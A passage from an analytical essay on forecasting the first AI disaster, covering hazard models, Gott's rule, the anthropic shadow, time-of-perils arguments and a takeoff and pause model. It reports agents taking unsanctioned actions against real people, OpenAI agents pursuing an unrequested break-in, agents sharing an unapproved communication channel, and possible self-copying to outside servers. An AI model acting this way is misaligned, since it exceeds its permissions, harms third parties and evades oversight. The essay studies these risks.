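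She can fix this by giving some probability to a hazard of exactly zero. If she adds zero to the earlier example as a fourth equally likely hazard, her probability that the disaster never happens rises from 25 percent at the start to 39 percent after 50 quiet years (own calculation). So a quiet record can support the claim that the disaster will never happen, but only for someone who gave that claim some probability to begin with.

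### A hazard with a gamma distribution

In continuous time, statisticians often describe an unknown hazard rate λ with a *gamma distribution*, which belongs to a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), where a and b are its two parameters, and its mean is a/b.

The family is popular because quiet years are easy to take into account. If the hazard is λ, the chance of t quiet years is e^(−λt). Multiplying the density by this turns e^(−bλ) into e^(−(b + t)λ), which is again a gamma distribution with b + t in place of b. Hence:

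effective hazard after t quiet years = a/(b + t)

survival probability at time t = (b/(b + t))ᵃ

We can think of a and b as an imaginary record in which the forecaster has already seen a disasters in b years. Real quiet years then lengthen the record without adding any disasters. After b quiet years the effective hazard has halved, so b measures how slowly she lowers her estimate. The three forecasters in the table (own calculation, in percent) all start at 4 percent a year.

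| a | b, in years | Effective hazard at the start | Effective hazard after 50 quiet years | Chance of an event within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.7 | 51 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 67 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 2.7 | 80 |

When a and b are both 1, the chance of an event in the next m years after t quiet ones is m/(t + m + 1), which is Laplace's formula. The event is certain to happen eventually, whatever the values of a and b.

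### When the underlying hazard is not constant

In the models so far, the danger is assumed to be the same every year, which hardly anyone believes about AI. Ord shows that the evidential effect remains even if the danger changes a good deal over time.

Ord first assumes a constant hazard that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. Average survival over t years is then (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). Once t is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), and the effective hazard is close to 1/t. If K is 10 percent a year, the effective hazard starts at 5 percent and falls to 1.9 percent after 50 quiet years and 1.0 percent after 100 (own calculation). K soon has little effect, because after t quiet years only hazards of about 1/t or less remain credible. Survival here eventually falls as a fixed power of time, a pattern called a power-law tail. Under a known constant hazard, survival falls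 exponentially, which is much faster in the long run. Ord notes that the economist Martin Weitzman used the same mathematics in 1998 to show that uncertainty about a constant discount rate makes the effective rate fall over time.

Next he lets the underlying hazard grow as a power of time, so that it equals k × t^β, where the forecaster knows β but not the scale k. The probability of survival still has a power-law tail, now falling as 1/t^(β+1), so the effective hazard is eventually close to (β + 1)/t. If β is 2, the underlying hazard quadruples every time the elapsed time doubles, yet after a long enough time without a disaster, the forecaster's estimate still falls, as 3/t. It falls because k must have been very small for decades of such steep growth to pass without a disaster.

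The change in the effective hazard has two parts. The average increase in the possible underlying hazards raises it, and the variance of those hazards under the forecaster's probabilities lowers it. When β is 2, the first part is larger in the early years, so the effective hazard rises. Later the variance is larger, and the effective hazard falls. A forecaster can believe that AI is becoming more dangerous every year and still be right to lower her estimate every year, if she was very unsure of the scale and the danger isn't growing too fast.

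The effect does not last if the danger grows exponentially. Ord finds that survival then no longer has a heavy tail. He suggests this as a reason why people's expected remaining years don't increase with age, since human mortality rises exponentially in later life. With his uniform uncertainty about the scale, the effective hazard settles at a constant level, because the evidence from continued survival only offsets the growth in danger. That level depends only on how fast the danger grows. If the underlying hazard doubles every ten years, it is about 7 percent a year, and if the hazard doubles every year, it is 50 percent (own calculations).

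It also fails if the hazard has a positive floor. Suppose the forecaster is sure that the hazard is at least 0.1 percent a year, as she is in the three-hazard example. Her effective hazard then falls towards 0.1 percent but never below it. After 500 quiet years it is 0.11 percent (own calculation), and further quiet years make almost no difference. Her effective hazard can keep falling towards zero only if she gives some probability to hazards arbitrarily close to zero.

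Ord also discusses a model by Nassim Taleb in which a thing's strength drifts up and down at random, and the thing fails when its strength first drops below some minimum. A long life is evidence that its strength has drifted upwards, though surviving doesn't itself make it stronger. In this model, the median remaining life is three times the life so far. AI danger might drift in the same way as the leading companies change or work more or less carefully, and the lack of an event so far would then be evidence that the danger is currently low.

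This reasoning can't establish that the danger itself has stayed the same. As Ord observes, a falling failure rate across a population might mean that each member is getting sturdier, or only that the fragile members fail first. We would have to inspect the members, or run repeated experiments on one of them, to know which. We have only one world and one record with no AI disaster in it so far, so we can't determine from that record whether the danger has shrunk or was small all along.

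### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula without mentioning hazards. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that each of us is a random intelligent observer and concluded with 95 percent confidence that our species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total.

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) bases the argument on the Copernican principle, the idea that our position in the world isn't special. If so, we come across most things at a random moment in their lives, and there is a 95 percent chance that we see a given thing during the middle 95 percent of its life. Its future is then between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. More generally, the chance that it will last at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y).

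Gott's formula treats the quiet record as something with a lifetime. If the record has lasted n years, the chance that it ends within the next m years is m/(n + m). Laplace's formula has an extra 1 in the denominator, which hardly matters once n is large. After 50 quiet years, Gott's formula gives a 2.0 percent chance of an event in the next year, and Laplace's gives 1.9 percent. The gamma model matches Gott's formula when a is 1 and b shrinks to zero, which means that the forecaster adds no prior record.

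Gott has tested his rule many times. When his paper appeared on 27 May 1993, 313 heads of state and government were in power. By July 2003, 312 of these cases were decided, assuming that no leader would stay in office past the age of 100, and his 95 percent range had been right in 295 of them. The rule also held for the 40 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that had closed, of the 44 running when the paper appeared.

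These successes are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem. By Gott's own figures, the rule is also right for about 96 percent of all the people alive in 1993, even though it gives a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120. Ord explains that if someone estimates every person's remaining life in every year of that person's life, always using the present age as the estimate, half the estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of deaths. Underestimates for the young balance overestimates for the old. A rule can therefore pass a test that combines all ages and still be badly wrong about something whose age we know.

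Caves (2008) bases his objection on this point in *Predicting future duration from present age*. He accepts that a thing observed at a random moment is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. But he argues that once we learn its age, the randomness of the moment no longer matters. We should then take our earlier probabilities for its total lifetime, rule out lifetimes shorter than its present age, and rescale the rest. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by members of his physics department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a random dog from the sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

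Gott's formula holds at a known age for only one set of starting probabilities, in which the density for a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². Gott gets this density by starting with one proportional to 1/T and multiplying by 1/T, because a longer life makes any particular age less likely. Caves thinks the multiplication is a mistake and that the forecaster has to assume 1/T² from the start. Either way, the forecaster must have no idea whether the thing will last for days or for millennia. Caves concludes that the rule is the best available bet when we can't identify any time scale, but that we can identify several for most human institutions.

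We can identify several timescales for AI disasters too, such as the time between model releases and the speed at which companies put new systems to use. Gott's formula also assumes that we are observing at a random moment. He says he would not use it at a wedding to predict the length of the marriage, because guests are invited to witness its beginning. Many people started to forecast AI disasters because powerful AI systems had just arrived, so this year looks more like a wedding than a random day. The formula is best treated as a check on Laplace's rule, and it adds little evidence of its own.

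### When a disaster would leave nobody to record it

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster could have found a disaster in the record but didn't. If the disaster would have killed everyone, any record she was alive to check would show none, so she seems to learn nothing from it about the chance of disaster.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) develop this worry for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural catastrophes. The anthropic shadow is their name for the events we can't find in our past because we would not be here if they had happened. In an example from their simplest model, a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given stretch of time, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have no catastrophe, and humanity survives in 5 of the other 50. Only 5 of the 55 worlds with survivors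 have a catastrophe in their past, which is 9 percent, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

As Q shrinks, this factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe us out. They apply this to an argument that particle colliders are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider could reach, without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that no one would have been alive to observe any other outcome. If they are right, and if the three hazards in the first example would cause human extinction, the forecaster's estimate stays at 3.7 percent forever.

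Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. He compares the shadow argument to a fishing story. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so catching no small fish gives her no evidence about how many live in the pond. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish there, the size of the holes is itself evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

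Being alive after 50 years is like having that second net. Once the forecaster knows she is alive, learning that humanity hasn't died out gives her no further evidence. But her being alive is also evidence about the hazard. Humanity had a 95 percent chance of surviving those 50 years if the hazard was 0.1 percent a year, but only a 0.5 percent chance if it was 10 percent.

The factor of 5.5 is arithmetically correct, but it describes what survivors will probably see if the true chance is one half, whereas we want to know the true chance given what we see. Suppose humanity has survived 11 periods with one catastrophe, the true chance is either 1/2 or 1/11 per period, and Q is 10 percent. Among worlds that survive all 11 periods, a record with exactly one catastrophe is about four times as common if the chance is 1/2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But a world is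 about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1/11. Together the two facts favour 1/11 by about 72 to one. We get exactly the same ratio if we ignore survival and treat the catastrophes as heads in 11 tosses of a coin (own calculation). Thomas accuses believers in the shadow of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when she interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

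He illustrates the point with Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet that faces no danger. Jill would exist whatever happened here, so she can treat our long survival as evidence that extinction is rare. Jack lives on Earth at the same time and knows everything she knows about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could affect how often volcanoes erupt. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes an imaginary planet where catastrophes never cause extinction, but each one may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. Everyone lives on to see either colour, and people who still see blue plainly have some evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

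Thomas expects most objections to target an earlier step. He compares Jill with a man who tosses a coin at home, and claims that both should reason in the same way from a known chance. If someone knows that the chance of heads is p, she should be confident of heads to degree p. But eruptions, unlike coin tosses, change how many people ever live. If a person who has forgotten who she is then finds out, her discovery favours worlds with few people, since any one person is a larger share of a small population. It therefore favours worlds that end early, which have fewer people. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise think. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) defends a principle for matching beliefs to known chances that blocks the argument. Others avoid it with the self-indication assumption, which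 says that one's own existence favours worlds with many people. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds no anthropic shadow on that assumption either.

Someone who accepts the doomsday argument may still give extinction a higher probability than Thomas does. But her reason is about how many people will ever live, and it doesn't justify discarding the historical record. Thomas's reply succeeds on the narrower question of whether to use that record.

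Whether our survival counts as evidence makes a large difference for natural risks, where the record is long. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the natural extinction rate from the 200,000 years that our species has existed. That record favours a rate of 1 in 100 million a year over a rate of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. They worried that much of the record might be an artefact of our being here to observe it, but Thomas argues that the whole factor is justified.

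For most forecast AI events, the dispute makes no difference. An accident that kills 50 people, or even a million, would leave billions alive to record it, so a quiet record was never guaranteed. The objection applies only to events that would kill everyone or nearly everyone, such as an AI system escaping human control and causing human extinction. Even for those events, it changes forecasts little at present. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that we can learn little from deep history about human-made dangers, and the relevant AI record is only a few years long. In the three-hazard example, a forecaster who counts four quiet years gives a chance of 2.9 percent, and one who does not count them gives 3.7 percent.

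Sarah's first net is a better analogy for AI events that can happen without anyone noticing. A model might copy itself to outside servers, or AI-written software might cause deaths that investigators attribute to something else. If people notice only half of such events, 50 apparently quiet years count for about as much as 25 truly quiet ones, and the estimated yearly danger in the three-hazard example rises from 0.5 to 0.9 percent (own calculation). The first event may also have happened already.

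## The view that the danger itself shrinks

A forecaster's estimate of the hazard can fall after years without a disaster, even if the hazard itself is constant. Many people expect the hazard to fall too, because researchers will learn to build safer systems or because a dangerous period of change will end. On this view, a forecaster can predict a falling hazard even if she knows today's hazard exactly. But she has to support that prediction with claims about what people will build and how much they will spend on safety, and years without a disaster are little evidence about either.

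### Danger from staying and danger from moving

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Gan applies the distinction to AI. *State hazard* comes from keeping an AI system in use at its present capability. The longer people run the system, the more chances it has to do something its developers did not want. *Step hazard* comes from training a system more capable than any before, when nobody yet knows how it will behave. This hazard depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. Gan compares the two to the dangers of a climb, where each day spent high up and each stretch climbed carries risk.

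State hazard falls if the world moves to a safer state or if people make the present one safer. Step hazard falls if the steps become safer, become less frequent or stop. Suppose each doubling of AI capability carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, and there is no risk while capability stays the same. With one doubling a year, the hazard is 2 percent a year. If progress slows to one doubling every two years, the hazard averages about 1 percent a year, but reaching any given capability is as dangerous as before. If progress ends after ten doublings, the total risk is 18 percent and the hazard is zero from then on. If the doublings never end, disaster is certain eventually (own calculations).

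### The time of perils

Some writers hope that humanity is passing through a short dangerous age and that lasting safety will follow. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the astronomer Carl Sagan with the best-known statement of this idea, the "time of perils", and name Derek Parfit and Toby Ord (*The Precipice*, 2020) among those who drew out its implications. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner summarise these writers' shared claim that technology has raised the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare), especially through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI. On this view, we therefore live in a unique period in which civilization will "secure stability or perish".

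The later fall in hazard has to be very large. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly hazard has to average about 0.00007 percent, roughly 1,400 times lower (own calculations).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that if the hazard is high today, we can hope for a long future only if we are in a time of perils, a period of high hazard that later falls. That is true, but it isn't evidence that the hazard will fall, and someone forecasting dates needs a reason to expect that it will.

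### Why standing still does not help

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which rises without limit. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazards over all time have a finite sum, so catastrophe is inevitable unless advancing technology eventually drives the hazard towards zero.

Stopping technological development wouldn't avoid this, because the hazard would stay at its present level, and any constant positive hazard eventually produces the event. In one thought experiment, a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

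The model also implies that faster technological progress can improve the chance of long-run survival. The cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Suppose humanity has to cross a range of technologies where the hazard is 0.2 percent a year. If the crossing takes 200 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.4 and the chance of survival is 67 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the crossing takes 100 years and the chance is 82 percent (own calculation). Faster progress may still raise the hazard in the near future, because more dangerous technologies arrive earlier, so the forecast risk for the next decade could rise even as long-run survival becomes more likely.

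But this model doesn't explain why advanced technology should be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if danger has been rising, anyone who speeds up progress on this basis alone is relying on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

### Safety as a luxury

They expect a reversal because richer societies buy more safety. In *Securing posterity*, an article for general readers in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner notes that we give up far more to prevent deaths than people did a hundred years ago, because we are richer and value life more. While a society is poor, it spends nearly everything on consumption, so growth brings danger. As it gets richer, it moves more of its resources into safety, and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, and similar models exist for pollution.

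In the 2024 model, technology A sets the most that society could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and a smaller x lowers it. In the model, β is assumed to be greater than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, as in the simulation, and technology doubles while society keeps its consumption unchanged, x halves and so does the hazard (2 × 1/4). If β were smaller than α, the hazard would rise even if society spent all its growth on safety, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

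The planner cuts x until the welfare from slightly more consumption just matches the expected loss from the extra danger. This gives the condition:

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × value of civilization's future

Here C is consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. If γ is 1.5, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by about 65 percent. For any γ above 1, the left side falls towards zero as C grows, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The hazard must therefore fall towards zero, and it falls fast enough to have a finite sum. Catastrophe is certain if γ is 1 or less, because the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t when γ is exactly 1 and settles at a positive level when γ is below 1.

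In the simulation, the planner makes no sacrifices at first, and the hazard rises by 2 percent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 percent today, peaks around 25 years from now and then falls. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. The authors chose the parameters to produce today's hazard and the approximate date of the peak, so neither is a finding.

The eventual fall in the hazard makes little difference to a forecast of the first catastrophe this century. In the long run, the simulated hazard falls by only 0.4 percent of its value each year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak. The chance that the first catastrophe happens is between 3 and 4 percent for the next 25 years, and the same for the 25 years after that (own calculations).

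The authors take γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, where values between 1 and 2 are common. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, says that models in which societies come to put safety ahead of growth "seem consistent with data". This supports the view that societies will shift toward safety, but it is weaker evidence that safety spending will rise fast enough, since that depends on α and β, which nobody has measured for AI.

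The curve also requires someone to act like the planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall, and its own scenarios have the hazard rise with consumption instead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, multiplying the hazard by 1/(1 + t)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent (own calculation). If k is 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but the cumulative hazard is infinite, so catastrophe is certain.

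### If the steps are the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger that comes from developing technologies rather than having them. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, however many run at once, faster progress only brings the same risks forward, and stopping avoids those that lie ahead. If simultaneous experiments make one another more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk. A planner who responds to the danger can change this result, because some protection covers many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether one laboratory or ten might release them, whereas the cost of safety equipment that every laboratory needs rises with the number of laboratories.

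The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) gives this trade-off more prominence. It concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate can be finite if the danger of experiments rises more than in proportion to their pace, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. The revised paper therefore does not recommend unlimited speed, but it still rejects the idea that stopping growth is safe.

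### A model of the AI transition

Gan's model covers months rather than centuries. It follows AI through a *takeoff*, from a system that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. At each moment:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

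Safety knowledge is measured in units of protection, and adding 0.69 units halves the hazard. Research on today's models also protects against every later model, unless some of the knowledge stops working as models become more capable.

The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judges that a takeoff at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. It also judges that a strict regime of outside risk assessment would cut the chance to about 40 percent. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. He finds that for the pause to have this effect, a year of safety research using the usual 5 percent of computing power must multiply all later hazard by about 0.36.

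The 0.36 therefore does not measure what safety research achieves. If the regime cut the chance only to 60 percent, the same procedure would give 0.64 (own calculation). Gan says that his inputs are not estimates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), he treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25 percent.

The monthly hazard starts the takeoff at 0.0047 and climbs to 1.20 by the time it ends. If that final rate continued for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 percent. The chance of catastrophe is about 29 percent in the first 15 months and, if the world gets through them, about 65 percent in the last three (own calculations). Fifteen months without a catastrophe are some evidence that the hazard is lower than feared throughout the takeoff, but a forecaster who projected that record forward would miss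 most of the danger.

The hazard then drops to zero because the model includes danger only during the takeoff. Gan suggests that a highly capable AI that is still under control could help align its successors with the goals their developers intend. Most of the fall therefore comes from an assumption about what happens at the end of the takeoff, though safety knowledge makes the earlier rise less steep.

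This assumption matters a great deal. If capability stopped at its final level but the danger of having such a system continued, with safety research still at its usual rate, the state hazard would start at about 0.6 a month and fall by 8.3 percent a month. Added up over all the following months, it would total about 7, so a world that had survived the takeoff would have roughly a 0.1 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Moving all computing power into safety research would raise this chance to about 8 percent (own calculations, which extend Gan's formulas beyond the period he fitted them to).

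### What a pause does

A pause stops step hazard at once, but state hazard stays at the existing model's level and falls only as safety research makes that model safer. The table applies Gan's formulas to a 12-month pause (own calculation; hazards are monthly rates). During the pause, safety research keeps its usual share and computing power does not grow. Afterwards, the laboratory resumes its original path.

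| Pause begins | Hazard just before | Hazard just after | Hazard at the end of the pause | Chance of catastrophe during the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | | | | 75% |
| At the start | 0.0047 | 0.0024 | 0.0008 | 40% |
| Month 15.1, halfway in capability | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 90% |

In every row the hazard halves when the pause begins, because Gan assumes that state and step hazard are equal along the full-speed path. The early pause works well because the existing model is still fairly safe while people learn. By month 17, the existing model is so dangerous that a year of waiting adds 1.37 to the cumulative hazard, while the new knowledge removes only 0.42 from later hazard. Under these assumptions, a pause helps only if it begins by month 15.9.

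The benefit of an early pause depends on whether safety research works and its results last. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if the laboratory also moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety. The cut is 44 points if half the knowledge is lost as models advance to the final level. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that only slows development, stretching the takeoff from 18 to 30 months, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points because the world spends longer with each dangerous model.

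*Agreements Have a Clock* notes that because computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that pauses reaches each later level with more of it. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research is useless, because the laboratory passes through the most dangerous levels faster. But if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of advances, catching up could add risk.

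Competition makes it less likely that anyone will take the time to build up safety knowledge. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it creates. The race takes 18 months, but a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months, giving safety knowledge more time to grow and cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent.

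### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who believe in a time of perils have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite his objection and concede that hoping for a reversal may seem naive if technology has raised the danger so far.

Protection today secures a vast future only if the danger later falls close to zero and stays there. If the hazard is 10 percent a century forever, humanity can expect to complete nine more centuries, and removing all danger from the present one would raise this to ten. At 1 percent a century, the same protection would raise the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases (own calculation). People who want to show that reducing existential risk has enormous value therefore have a motive to assume that the danger will fall, so it is reasonable to ask them for an argument.

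According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of one of Thorstad's papers, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument available. But he points out that in Aschenbrenner's original model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Without the link to consumption, he sees no strong reason to expect those risks to fall as societies get richer.

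Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism. In that model, technology can raise the hazard directly, even when society's consumption choice stays the same. That answers the objection as stated, but the model still assumes that giving up consumption can reduce the danger faster than technology adds to it. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in his first draft that averting catastrophe may be impossible if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

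The steep fall that Thorstad requires is also hard to get from this model. If the hazard fell at the simulation's long-run rate, it would take nearly two thousand years after its peak to reach the level that gives humanity an even chance of lasting a million years (own calculation). Economic growth may eventually make the world safe, but that gives an AI forecaster little reason to lower her estimate of the hazard in the 2030s.

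### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

An advanced AI that reliably does what people want would be a faster route to safety. A reader in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asks why Aschenbrenner's graphs span hundreds of years, when people who discuss AI risk usually expect humanity to either go extinct or build an aligned AI within 20 to 100 years. An aligned AI would make the hazard fall as steeply as Thorstad asks, and Gan's assumption about the end of the takeoff is a version of this idea.

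The claim applies only to a world that has already survived the arrival of very powerful AI, so the hazard could still be high and rising until then. The same reader mentions Wei Dai's argument that safe advanced AI is harder to build than the unsafe kind. If he is right, the dangerous systems could come first.

One success would also not be enough if capability keeps advancing, because each new generation of AI would have to be aligned too. Suppose the first generation after the takeoff carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and each later one carries half the risk of the one before. The chance that no generation causes a catastrophe is then about 81 percent. If the nth generation instead carries a risk of 10/n percent (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually (own calculations). Aligned AI therefore has to make its successors safer quickly enough, or help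 end the dangerous advances.

It would also have to deal with more than loss of control. People could use an obedient AI to build weapons, and a developer with a safe system might have rivals without one. I would give some weight to the claim that the hazard could become very low, but only after a specific achievement that nobody can yet date. The claim doesn't justify a forecast in which the hazard starts falling next year.

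Society could survive a smaller first event, such as an accident with 50 deaths, and respond with better rules and safer designs, as it has after other kinds of disaster. That response would lower the hazard of a second accident but could not affect the date of the first. Before the first accident, the hazard can fall only if people learn from incidents below the threshold or take precautions without waiting for a disaster.

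## The view that the chance holds steady or rises

The danger can grow even as AI companies learn from small incidents, if AI systems become more capable or more widely used faster than they become safer. A forecaster who holds this view also distrusts the record of periods without the event, because that record comes from weaker systems than the ones she is asked about.

### Quiet years with weaker systems

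Critics of Laplace-style forecasts about AI object that the rule treats every year as the same kind of trial, even though the technology keeps improving. The rule assumes that the order of quiet and disastrous years doesn't matter, as Broad's urn shows. Critics often describe this incorrectly as an assumption of independence. If AI is becoming more dangerous, the order does matter, because disasters are more likely in later years.

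Ord showed that a forecaster's estimate can fall even while the danger grows, but this only partly answers the critics, because his forecaster knows the shape of the growth. If the danger instead begins only when AI systems reach some capability that none has had before, a forecaster would expect no event before that point, however dangerous the later systems turn out to be. She therefore learns nothing about those systems from the years without an event.

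Less extreme cases work the same way. In the three-hazard example, suppose the next generation of systems has a yearly hazard of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and the systems of the past four years had a tenth of that hazard. Four quiet years then lower the effective hazard for the next generation from 3.7 percent to only 3.6 percent, rather than to 2.9 percent as before (own calculation).

Steep growth in the hazard also makes a quiet record weaker evidence. If the hazard has always doubled every year, this year's is half of next year's, last year's was a quarter, and so on, so all the hazards to date add up to next year's alone. Even an endless quiet record would then be no better evidence than a single quiet year at next year's level of danger. Steady doubling also narrows the range of likely dates. If the forecaster knows the scale of the danger, her probability that the event has happened rises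 from 10 to 90 percent in about four and a half doublings (own calculation). With a hazard that doubles yearly, a forecast of 10 percent by 2040 therefore commits her to roughly 90 percent by the middle of the 2040s.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has admitted to relying on an outdated judgement of this kind. In some tests it gave AI agents access to the open internet, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In July 2026, agents in one such test took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, to an extent AISI had not anticipated.

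The objection is strongest for loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for this. Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not complete key steps needed to copy themselves to new hardware. If that is right, the chance of losing control has been close to zero so far, and the years without an incident are almost no evidence about systems that will have those capabilities. The experts' conclusion supports a low estimate for the next few months, but the lack of incidents so far gives a forecaster little reason to lower her estimate for the 2030s.

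The experts used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it is now out of date. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI worked together for several days on a break-in that nobody had asked for. OpenAI stopped them, so this was not loss of control in the experts' sense, but the agents kept track of their work, unlike those the experts described. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news summary from September 2026, repeats the experts' conclusion but also mentions recent cases of agents acting on their own.

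The capability objection removes a reason to lower the estimate but doesn't give a reason to raise it, since stronger systems might also be safer. It also applies less to disasters that begin with faulty code or misleading advice. AI systems could already produce both in 2023, so the years since then without such a disaster do count as evidence.

### More uses at a lower chance each

The yearly hazard also depends on exposure, the number of occasions on which the event could happen. If each use of an AI system has the same small chance p of causing the event, and people use such systems N times in a year, then:

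yearly hazard = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ p × N

Suppose the chance that a single run of an AI agent causes the event falls tenfold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million, while the number of runs rises from 100,000 to 3 million a year. The yearly hazard triples from 1 to 3 percent (own calculation), even though a developer could truthfully report a tenfold improvement in safety per run.

The hazard falls only if the chance per use falls faster than use grows. If use triples every year, the chance per use has to drop by more than two thirds every year. Small differences in that rate have large effects over a long period. With a yearly drop of 70 percent, the hazard shrinks by a tenth each year. If it starts at 1 percent, the hazards of all future years add up to 0.1, which leaves about a 90 percent chance that the event never happens. With a yearly drop of 60 percent, the hazard grows by a fifth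 each year, and the event is certain to happen eventually (own calculations).

Use can't triple forever. Almost a billion people already use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the number of users can grow only about eightfold more. But one person can start many agents, and agents can start others. Runs are also getting longer. According to the same report, the time agents can work on their own has doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. If the chance of a serious failure is constant per minute of work, a run that lasts twice as long is about twice as likely to have one, so a count of runs understates the growth in exposure.

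The formula also assumes that runs fail independently, and the July break-in showed that this assumption is unsafe. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an unapproved communication channel. Suppose 1,000 runs each have a 0.1 percent chance of failure. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance is only 0.1 percent, but the failure involves all 1,000 (own calculation). For a given chance per run, links between agents therefore make a first small incident less likely, but they make a first large one more likely if it takes hundreds of simultaneous failures to cause it.

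### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Developers and AISI have reported several first events, all far less severe than a disaster with 50 deaths:

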